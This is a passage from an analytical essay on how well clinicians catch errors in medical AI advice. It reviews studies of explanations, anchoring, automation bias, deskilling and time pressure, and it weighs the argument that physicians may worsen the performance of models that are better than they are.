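Some studies that favour explanations measured whether clinicians accepted the advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a program's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with a clinical explanation. Acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation. Clinicians who trusted the system more, were more satisfied with it and found it easier to use accepted more of its advice.

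This is useful to a designer who wants clinicians to read and use an explanation, and a chart of SHAP values does need some interpretation. But a rise in acceptance, like a rise in agreement, doesn't show that clinicians made better decisions, because they may be accepting more wrong advice as well as more right advice. The medical students accepted more of both, and in the experiment on operating times, explanations raised trust without consistently improving the forecasts.

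Clinicians may ask for explanations that don't help them. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 healthcare professionals about a tool that recommends whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. Twenty wanted to know which factors had contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. The participants then decided whether to admit five invented patients using the tool's score alone, and five others using the score and an explanation. The explanation consisted of a chart of SHAP values and a plot showing the patient among everyone in the tool's training data, with their scores and outcomes. It made no significant difference to participants' trust in the tool, their satisfaction with it or their understanding of how it worked.

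The researchers had also planted errors, so the study is a small test of the catch rate. The tool considers only how severe the COVID-19 is, and one patient in each set needed admission because of cancer treatment. One of them, three days after chemotherapy, had kidney trouble from the rapid breakdown of tumour cells, and the tool would have sent him home. A chart of the tool's factors could in principle have reminded participants that they had contextual knowledge the tool lacked, if they noticed that chemotherapy wasn't on the chart. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias but also increased over-reliance for a substantial group of participants. Each set had only one wrong recommendation, about a different patient each time, so we can't tell from this experiment which effect is larger.

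### Who opens the explanation?

In most of the experiments above, the explanation appeared on the screen in every case, but on a ward a clinician often has to click to see it. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff who care for people with HIV in South Carolina, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. They showed the staff a mock-up of a tool that displays the risk of viral failure (when treatment has stopped controlling the virus) and the factors behind the estimate.

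One clinician said they might open the explanation if the tool rated a patient as high risk and their own impression was moderate or low. If the two matched, the clinician said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation." Wu and colleagues generalize from this remark that clinicians need explanations mainly when they disagree with the tool. The remark is one person's comment on a mock-up with invented risks, so it doesn't show how often clinicians behave this way. It does agree with *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, in which people considered explanations most important when a result differed from the clinician's own judgement.

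Other participants wanted explanations to help them decide how to help the patient, and they might open one even if they already agreed with the estimate. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no way to get to appointments, they would fix that first. Another would ask a social worker about housing if homelessness accounted for much of the risk.

If clinicians do open explanations only when they disagree with a tool, this limits how much explanations can raise the catch rate. Suppose a tool makes 100 wrong predictions on a yes-or-no question, and a clinician disagrees with 40 of them. In the other 60 cases she has made the same mistake, so she doesn't open the explanation or see any bad reasoning in it. In the 40 cases where she does open it, she is already right. The explanation may give her the confidence to keep her answer when she would otherwise have deferred to the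 tool, or it may lead her to abandon it, but it can't help her catch more than 40 errors.

Opening explanations only on disagreement works better when the tool is right. A clinician who disagrees with a right prediction has made a mistake, and the explanation may lead her to correct it. Among the medical students who began with a wrong diagnosis, reasons for right advice raised accuracy by 13.8 points. This habit could therefore lower the spoil rate while doing little for the catch rate.

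## Why do clinicians let a model's errors through?

Clinicians miss some of a model's errors because they would have made the same mistakes alone. A physician who takes a clot in the lung for pneumonia won't notice when the model does the same. Clinicians also miss errors they could have caught. They may settle on the model's answer before forming their own, never learn from patients' outcomes that it was wrong, or have no time to check. After months of using the model, they may also have lost some of the skill needed to check it.

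### Anchoring on the advice

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a radiologist reading a mammogram without the model would rate it 4 on the BI-RADS scale, meaning it looks suspicious. If the screen already shows the model's rating of 2, for a harmless finding, she has to decide whether the image justifies changing that rating. A faint shadow that would have led her to choose 4 on her own may not be enough to make her reject the 2.

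*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how far wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented it. To make the product credible, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

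| Readers | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Break-even accuracy of the suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The inexperienced readers corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions but replaced about 20% of the right ones with wrong answers, so they could improve only on advice that was right less than half the time. Of the 40 test suggestions, 70% were right, and only the very experienced readers could improve on advice that accurate.

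Sánchez warns against applying these figures to a clinic, because the system was fake, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a product in clinical use would make. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares right advice with wrong advice and can't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

A smaller 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues did include that comparison. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service each read 60 examinations with and without an AI system's prompts, while a camera tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have treated an unmarked image as a sign that nothing was there. According to Sánchez, their gaze changed only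 when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that the prompts affected how they searched as well as what they concluded. The size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment had only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set. It is still good evidence of automation bias, because the same readers found many of these cancers without the AI.

Training in AI may not fully protect physicians from a model's errors. A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot, identified as ChatGPT-4o in the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). For half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the chatbot's suggestions on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than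 those who received the unaltered suggestions.

The result shows that the course did not make physicians immune to the chatbot's errors, but not whether it helped, since every participant had taken it. It also doesn't show how much of the gap came from wrong advice making physicians do worse. Suppose physicians working alone would score 70%, and that right advice raises this to 85% while wrong advice lowers it to 65%. The trial would find a gap of 20 points, with 15 coming from the benefit of right advice and only 5 from the harm of wrong advice. On the other hand, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the trial, stresses that physicians chose whether to use the chatbot. Those who didn't consult it on a case never saw the planted error, so the average understates the effect on those who did.

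Receiving outside advice may affect clinicians more than whether that advice comes from a model or a person. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

How hard the advice is to check probably matters more. A radiologist can quickly verify a box around a spot on a scan because she only has to look inside it. To check a proposed diagnosis, a physician has to do much the same reasoning as she would to reach one herself. Sánchez offers this as an untested explanation for why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

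### Outcomes that seem to confirm the error

A clinician who follows a wrong recommendation might learn of the error from the patient's outcome and trust the model less next time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn this way. They recruited 223 physicians online and asked them to treat patients who had an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug of unproven effectiveness.

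Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and 30 only slightly sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were useless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

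At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
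| Drug works, "slightly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing, "slightly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments. When the drug worked, they therefore withheld a useful treatment from nearly half of the patients with the wrong label. When the drug had no effect, they gave it to most of the patients labelled highly sensitive and came to believe that it helped.

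The physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. In the first experiment, an average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would then recover. Anyone who looked only at which group did better would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients well. To discover the error, a physician would have had to compare only the patients she had treated, about 70% of whom would recover whatever their label.

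That comparison gives one physician fairly weak evidence. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, about one physician in six would see the two recovery rates differ by at least 20 points through chance alone. A physician who began by trusting the AI could reasonably have kept believing that the groups differed modestly.

Small samples don't explain the ratings in the second experiment. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. Both groups had the same expected recovery rate, and chance would seldom put their actual rates more than 25 points apart. Yet the average ratings were 47 and 68. The physicians may have paid little attention to the untreated patients. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A physician who looked only at the treated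 patients would have thought the drug worked well.

Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among members of the public, so medical training did not seem to protect against it. They accept that the task was artificial. The participants were self-reported physicians who knew nothing about the disease beyond what the screen showed, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Deferring to a label may be sensible in these conditions, and physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues reply that this might explain the treatment decisions, but the ratings should still have reflected the recoveries the physicians saw.

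In a survey included in the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average and answered 20 questions about their attitudes to AI in general. Neither their ratings nor their attitudes were clearly related to how often they gave the drug, so in this group a physician's opinion of AI was a poor guide to whether she would follow a wrong label.

Learning from a model's errors is harder in hospitals, because an outcome may take days to appear and the physician may never hear of it. Some errors also go unnoticed. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff of possible sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff can notice a false alert, but a physician who diagnoses sepsis herself has little reason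 to ask whether the model should have warned her. As Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge how a model performs across a hospital.

### Time and fatigue

Checking a recommendation takes much longer than accepting it, so time pressure should lead clinicians to let more errors through. Two experiments with pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, partly support this idea.

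In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists tended to go along with the model's estimate when it was close to their own, a form of confirmation bias. Time pressure weakened this tendency but seemed to make the pathologists less confident and more reliant on the model. The researchers suggest that people in a hurry accept the model's estimate whether or not it fits their own judgement, but they inferred this from the overall pattern and did not test it directly.

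*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although the researchers say this may be partly because of how they simulated the pressure. Time pressure did seem to make each instance more severe, because performance with wrong advice fell further than time pressure alone would explain.

Emergency physicians in one hospital became less likely to use an AI tool the longer they had been on shift. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system that combines several large language models to give advice in the emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each additional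 hour on shift.

At that hourly rate, a physician with an even chance of opening the tool at the start of her shift has about a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to exhaustion, but his figures relate use to hours on shift, not to tiredness, and later hours may also bring fuller waiting rooms or different patients. Fatigue within a shift also can't easily explain a decline over four weeks, since physicians presumably rested between shifts. Some may have lost interest once the system was no longer new, or decided it wasn't worth the time.

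A physician who doesn't open a tool can't accept its mistakes, so falling use removes the model's help without letting its errors through. If a hospital introduced the system as a check on tired physicians, the check would be missing late in the shift, when they may need it most. Reviewers of the SHAKED trial judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, so unopened advice would usually have been sound. With only one questionable output in the sample, the trial provides almost no evidence about whether physicians catch errors.

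The studies suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on how the recommendation reaches the clinician. A hurried clinician may skip a recommendation she has to open, but she is more likely to accept one that is already on the screen or in the order form, because ignoring it takes more effort than accepting it. Physicians in the trial also opened SHAKED selectively, with about three times the odds of use for radiology consultations. Its errors on the cases for which physicians open it therefore matter more than its average accuracy on all patients.

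### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through regular use of a model. It could let errors through even when a clinician is suspicious and has time to check the recommendation, because she may no longer be able to see what the model has missed. Researchers had long warned of deskilling but had mostly not measured it.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. The AI draws a box around suspected growths as the camera moves. Endoscopists judge their work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and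 the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the drop in adenoma detection is real, endoscopists who switched the AI off were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study compared two periods without randomisation. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and seasonal changes or other trends could also have lowered the rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI, but three months in one country is a short record.

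Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
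|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced endoscopists while it was on. The apparent lasting gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappears when the analysis accounts for who did the examinations, because three endoscopists did 25 or fewer in the last phase and found relatively few polyps in them. Experienced endoscopists barely changed as a group, though three of the six found more polyps at the end than at the beginning and three found fewer.

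The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade after endoscopists stop using AI. They also cite a study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on, which could explain how they develop a habit of waiting for the AI's box. The Polish study is more relevant to catching errors, since clinicians checking a model are still using it.

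The Norwegian result is less reassuring for two other reasons. In an earlier colonoscopy trial, the AI helped mainly with adenomas under 10 millimetres, many of them 5 millimetres or less. Any loss of skill may also be greatest for these small growths, but the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest ones. The experienced Norwegian clinicians also gained nothing from the AI when they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose a skill.

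The inexperienced Norwegians' last phase came, on average, 17 months after their first. Trainees usually improve in that time, so steady results could hide a loss of skill that practice made up for. The same objection applies to any study of this kind, including a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital adopted AI.

None of these studies counted the growths that the AI missed, so the link from deskilling to uncaught errors is an inference, though a reasonable one. Working alone, the breast-screening readers in Taib's experiment found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. If years of AI use weakened that skill, they would be less able to catch the AI's errors.

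### Why rare errors are hardest to catch

A better model makes fewer errors, but each one becomes harder to recognise. Suppose a physician judges 1,000 of a model's recommendations, and doubts 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| | Model 80% accurate | Model 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations she doubts | 120 of 200 | 6 of 10 |
| Right recommendations she doubts | 40 of 800 | about 50 of 990 |
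| Share of her doubts that are justified | 75% | 11% |

Suppose a clinician checks the recommendations of a weaker and a stronger model, and her judgement is equally good with both. Three out of four of her doubts about the weaker model are justified, but eight out of nine of her doubts about the stronger one are false alarms. After enough false alarms she will probably learn to ignore her doubts, and then all 10 of the stronger model's errors get through.

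She also gets little practice at catching errors. If she sees 20 recommendations a day from the model that is right 99% of the time, one is wrong every five days on average, and she may never learn which one. In the mammography experiment, ten right suggestions in a row were enough to introduce the product, while a model this accurate would make about 100 right recommendations for every wrong one.

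The experiments described here provide little evidence about errors this rare. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, the physicians who received chatbot errors saw them in half of their cases, and Taib and colleagues chose examinations with many AI errors. Participants who meet an error every few cases have more chances to become suspicious than a physician on a ward does. Clinicians could therefore catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the experiments, although far fewer patients would be exposed to an error. The physicians treating Lyndsay syndrome did not notice that the labels were useless for all 60 patients, which suggests that frequent errors can also go unrecognised when each case seems plausible.

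### Clinicians who resist wrong advice

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions, more than twice the rate of inexperienced ones, and were just as good at keeping right suggestions. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. Even the most experienced radiologists in the experiment, however, gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

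Experience did not help in the same way with Lyndsay syndrome. The physicians had worked for an average of 13 years in the first experiment and nearly 11 in the second, but they still behaved like members of the public. The difference may be that a radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can compare a suggestion with her own reading of the image, while nobody has experience of an invented disease. Experience should therefore protect a clinician more when the case gives her independent grounds for an answer than when she has only the model's recommendation and a few outcomes.

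Only some of the advice clinicians receive is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI improved the pathologists' performance overall, and automation bias did not appear to be the main bias. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study relied too little on the model, giving its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

The largest test in routine care is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for standard reading. If radiologists had begun to overlook many cancers that the AI failed to mark, more women should have developed symptoms before their next screening. The rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance but gives no sign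 of harm. The trial measured only the combined result, so the AI's extra detections may have outweighed some cancers that radiologists missed but would have found without it.

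## Does correction do harm once the model is better than the clinician?

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026) that once a model is consistently better than physicians, a human who is there to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance." They write that language models already match or outperform physicians at getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen because models are improving and physicians may lose skills by using them.

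Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care would come from physicians aided by AI and that care from AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors, who were responding to him, expect the reverse. They think autonomous AI will probably be ready for some clinical work, maybe much of it, by 2030.

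Two of the authors have a financial interest in that outcome. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, and his son Neal is Curai's chief executive. Curai treats patients online with AI and employs physicians for prescriptions and complicated cases. Emanuel, a bioethicist and oncologist at the University of Pennsylvania, declared grants and consulting work. These interests are a reason to check the evidence the authors chose, though they don't make the argument wrong.

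The article is an essay, though some reports made it sound like new research, including Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), whose title means "study" in Italian. The authors reviewed articles on AI in medicine published since January 2024, but treated no patients and ran no experiment. Their conclusion is a forecast, which epocrates quotes them as calling "unsettling" but probable.

### How little a strong model leaves to correct

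The best argument for the authors' conclusion is that correction gives a net gain only if c ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a), where c is clinicians' catch rate, s is their spoil rate and a is the model's accuracy. If a model is right 98% of the time, the catch rate must be more than 49 times the spoil rate. In 1,000 cases the model makes 20 errors and gives 980 right answers. Clinicians who catch 40% of the errors correct 8, so there is a net gain only if they spoil at most 7 of the 980 right answers, which is less than 1%.

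A model that is 98% accurate makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Clinicians who correct all 20 will still do worse than the model if they wrongly change more than 20 of its 980 right answers, or about 2%. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues rejected between 6% and 9% of GPT-4's right diagnoses, even with the format of advice that worked best for them. If they rejected a 98% accurate model's right diagnoses at the same rate, they would be less accurate than the model alone.

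A physician who knew that a model was right 98% of the time could decide to override it only for reasons as decisive as a broken leg. She could then improve on it even if she would diagnose only 70% of cases correctly on her own. Her unaided accuracy doesn't determine whether her overrides help, so the model's being better than the physician doesn't by itself show that she makes it worse. Showing that also requires evidence of how people behave when they can correct a model that is better than they are.

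### When some errors do more harm than others

The condition also counts every error equally. To allow for differences, let w be the average harm prevented by a corrective override divided by the average harm caused by a harmful one. Clinicians then reduce total harm if

c × (1 − a) × w > s × a

which is the same as

c ÷ s > a ÷ ((1 − a) × w).

If the errors clinicians catch are 10 times as harmful as the errors they introduce (w = 10), clinicians checking a 98% accurate model need a catch rate only 4.9 times their spoil rate. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied behaved as if a missed finding were about twice as bad as a false alarm. If every error they caught were a miss and every error they introduced a false alarm, w would be 2 and the required ratio 24.5.

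The value of w depends on which errors clinicians catch. Suppose 2 of the model's 20 errors are dangerous, such as sending home a patient with a clot in the lung, and do 100 units of harm each, while the other 18 do 1 unit each. Clinicians correct 8 errors and introduce 49 minor ones, a spoil rate of 5%.

| | Accuracy | Dangerous errors | Minor errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 98.0% | 2 | 18 | 218 |
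| Clinicians catch 1 dangerous error and 7 minor ones | 93.9% | 1 | 60 | 160 |
| Clinicians catch 8 minor errors | 93.9% | 2 | 59 | 259 |

In the second row, the clinicians are much less accurate than the model but do less harm overall. In the third, they are just as accurate as in the second but do more harm than the model. Clinicians can also introduce dangerous errors. If one of the 49 correct answers they changed to wrong ones in the second row were a clot that the model had identified, the total would rise to 259 there too.

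Preventing a rare dangerous error can justify many small losses from mistaken corrections, but only if clinicians are good at finding the dangerous errors. A hospital that wants to keep clinicians in charge for this reason needs to know how often, in dangerous cases, they correct the model's errors and how often they override its correct recommendations. Experiments with a few dozen cases include too few dangerous ones to measure these rates.

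### People paired with a better AI

The broadest evidence on how people behave when working with AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

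People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Emanuel and colleagues rely most on this last finding.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, little better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, so they must have changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues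 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

In more than 95% of the setups, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, which is how hospitals use most models. At least 20 of the experiments were medical, according to Medical Economics, but many of the others tested online workers or students. The results varied widely. The researchers estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

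A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies is more directly relevant. Medical Economics reports that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, and presents this as a similar conclusion. It is a weaker one, because a team that fails to beat the AI may still have matched it. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes an analysis of 52 studies, apparently the same one, in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

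Emanuel and his co-authors also point to chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no unaided human has beaten an unaided computer since 2005. By 2017, programs alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and programs. If the teams were still ahead until shortly before then, for about a decade people could still improve on the play of programs that beat them, and the same could happen in medicine. Chess is also an unusually favourable case for the machine, because both players see the whole board, while a physician sometimes has contextual knowledge that the model lacks.

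### A chatbot that outscored the physicians using it

The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial run at the end of 2023. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the likeliest, and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians, who did not know which group had written each answer, scored every part of it.

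The median score was 76% for physicians with the chatbot and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 each case three times without a physician, its median score was 92%.

The trial can't establish that the physicians spoiled a superior system's answers, though it looks that way. They had a chat window and could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked, rather than receiving its finished answer and deciding whether to override it. A fifth of them had never used such a program before, while the researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts. Some physicians may never have seen the answer that would have scored 92%, and others may have seen it and rejected it. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit. The result prompted a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, of better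 ways for clinicians and chatbots to work together.

The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they could not talk to the patients, examine them or decide what to look for. They worked from cases that gave the history, examination findings and laboratory results, and other clinicians had already selected and summarised the relevant facts. Partly for this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

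A related trial asked 92 physicians how they would manage the patients in five written cases. This time GPT-4 did help. It raised scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues later gave the cases from both trials to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering.

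| Median score | Diagnosis, 6 cases | Management, 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual sources | 74% | 34% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

On the management cases, physicians using GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so their involvement neither improved its performance nor made it worse. Wei Xing, a specialist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, suspects that the physicians may have deferred to it without thinking independently. That is possible, but two groups can have the same median score without giving the same answers.

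The management column also shows how quickly the comparison can go out of date. The newer model, o1-preview, scored more than twice as much as GPT-4, which had been only slightly ahead of the unaided physicians. But no physician in either trial used o1-preview, so its score doesn't show whether physicians would correct it or spoil its answers. The comparison between the rows is also imperfect because the physicians' scores came from the earlier trials. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter about the study by allenlimd, argues that the 55-point gap on the management cases can't be attributed cleanly to the model's superiority.

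### Second opinions in a Boston emergency department

The most realistic part of the *Science* study used the records of 76 patients at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers asked o1, the finished version of the model, for a list of possible diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency physician had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two experienced internal-medicine physicians wrote their own lists from the same text. Two other physicians judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close, without knowing the list's source.

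| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was largest when the least information was available. It was right for 9 more patients at the first stage, but only 2 more by admission.

An earlier version of Brodeur and colleagues' paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), lists what the model and the physicians could read. At first this was the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the nurse's note and presumed diagnosis, the vital signs, and how the patient had arrived. Later they also had the emergency physician's account of the illness, the examination findings, and laboratory and imaging reports. At admission they had the ward team's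 assessment and plan. The model's higher scores at the later stages therefore depended partly on the work of the doctors treating the patient, much as the length-of-stay models learned from doctors' orders.

The two physicians in the comparison never met the patients, so they couldn't ask when the pain had started or notice that someone was struggling to finish a sentence. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the study does not test the model on people whom an emergency department sends home. For those people, a long list of serious possible diagnoses could lead to unnecessary tests.

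This is good evidence that a model can beat physicians at one of the five tasks when both work from the record. Brodeur and colleagues did not test physicians and the model together, so the result is not evidence that physicians would make the model worse. The model is also far from 98% accurate. If its lists are treated as recommendations, they are right in 67.1% of cases at the first stage, and clinicians would need a catch rate just over twice their spoil rate to improve on them. At admission, they would need a catch rate 4.4 times their spoil rate. Both ratios are far easier to reach than the 49 needed when a model is 98% accurate.

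The researchers also looked at dangerous errors, using a separate set of written teaching cases. They measured the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared on each list at the patient's first assessment. The model's median was 92%, not significantly better than that of GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. With only 18 responses from the model, the comparison could have missed a real difference. Even so, the model's clear lead in other parts of the study did not extend to the errors that would count most in the weighted condition.

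### Physicians who had more information than the model

Many critics say that written cases remove what physicians would normally use to outperform a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that text-only cases make physicians compete on the AI's "home turf", and that concluding from them that AI has overtaken physicians is like concluding that calculators have replaced mathematicians.

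The objection is right about several of the studies cited in the *JAMA* article. In one, a Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which is not how physicians normally practise. In another, Google's AMIE, a language model built for medical conversations, questioned simulated patients. Physicians who judged the conversations rated its handling of the patient's complaint favourably in 97% of cases, against 50% for the physicians it was compared with. Real patients, unlike these scripted ones, may leave out the most important symptom.

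But physicians haven't always outperformed models, even when they had more information. NEJM Journal Watch describes an experiment in which AMIE and board-certified clinicians worked on more than 300 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The clinicians saw the patient's history and test results and AMIE saw only the history, but AMIE was better than unaided clinicians at listing the right diagnosis. These were teaching cases, chosen because they were difficult and unusual, which favors a program with information on thousands of rare diseases.

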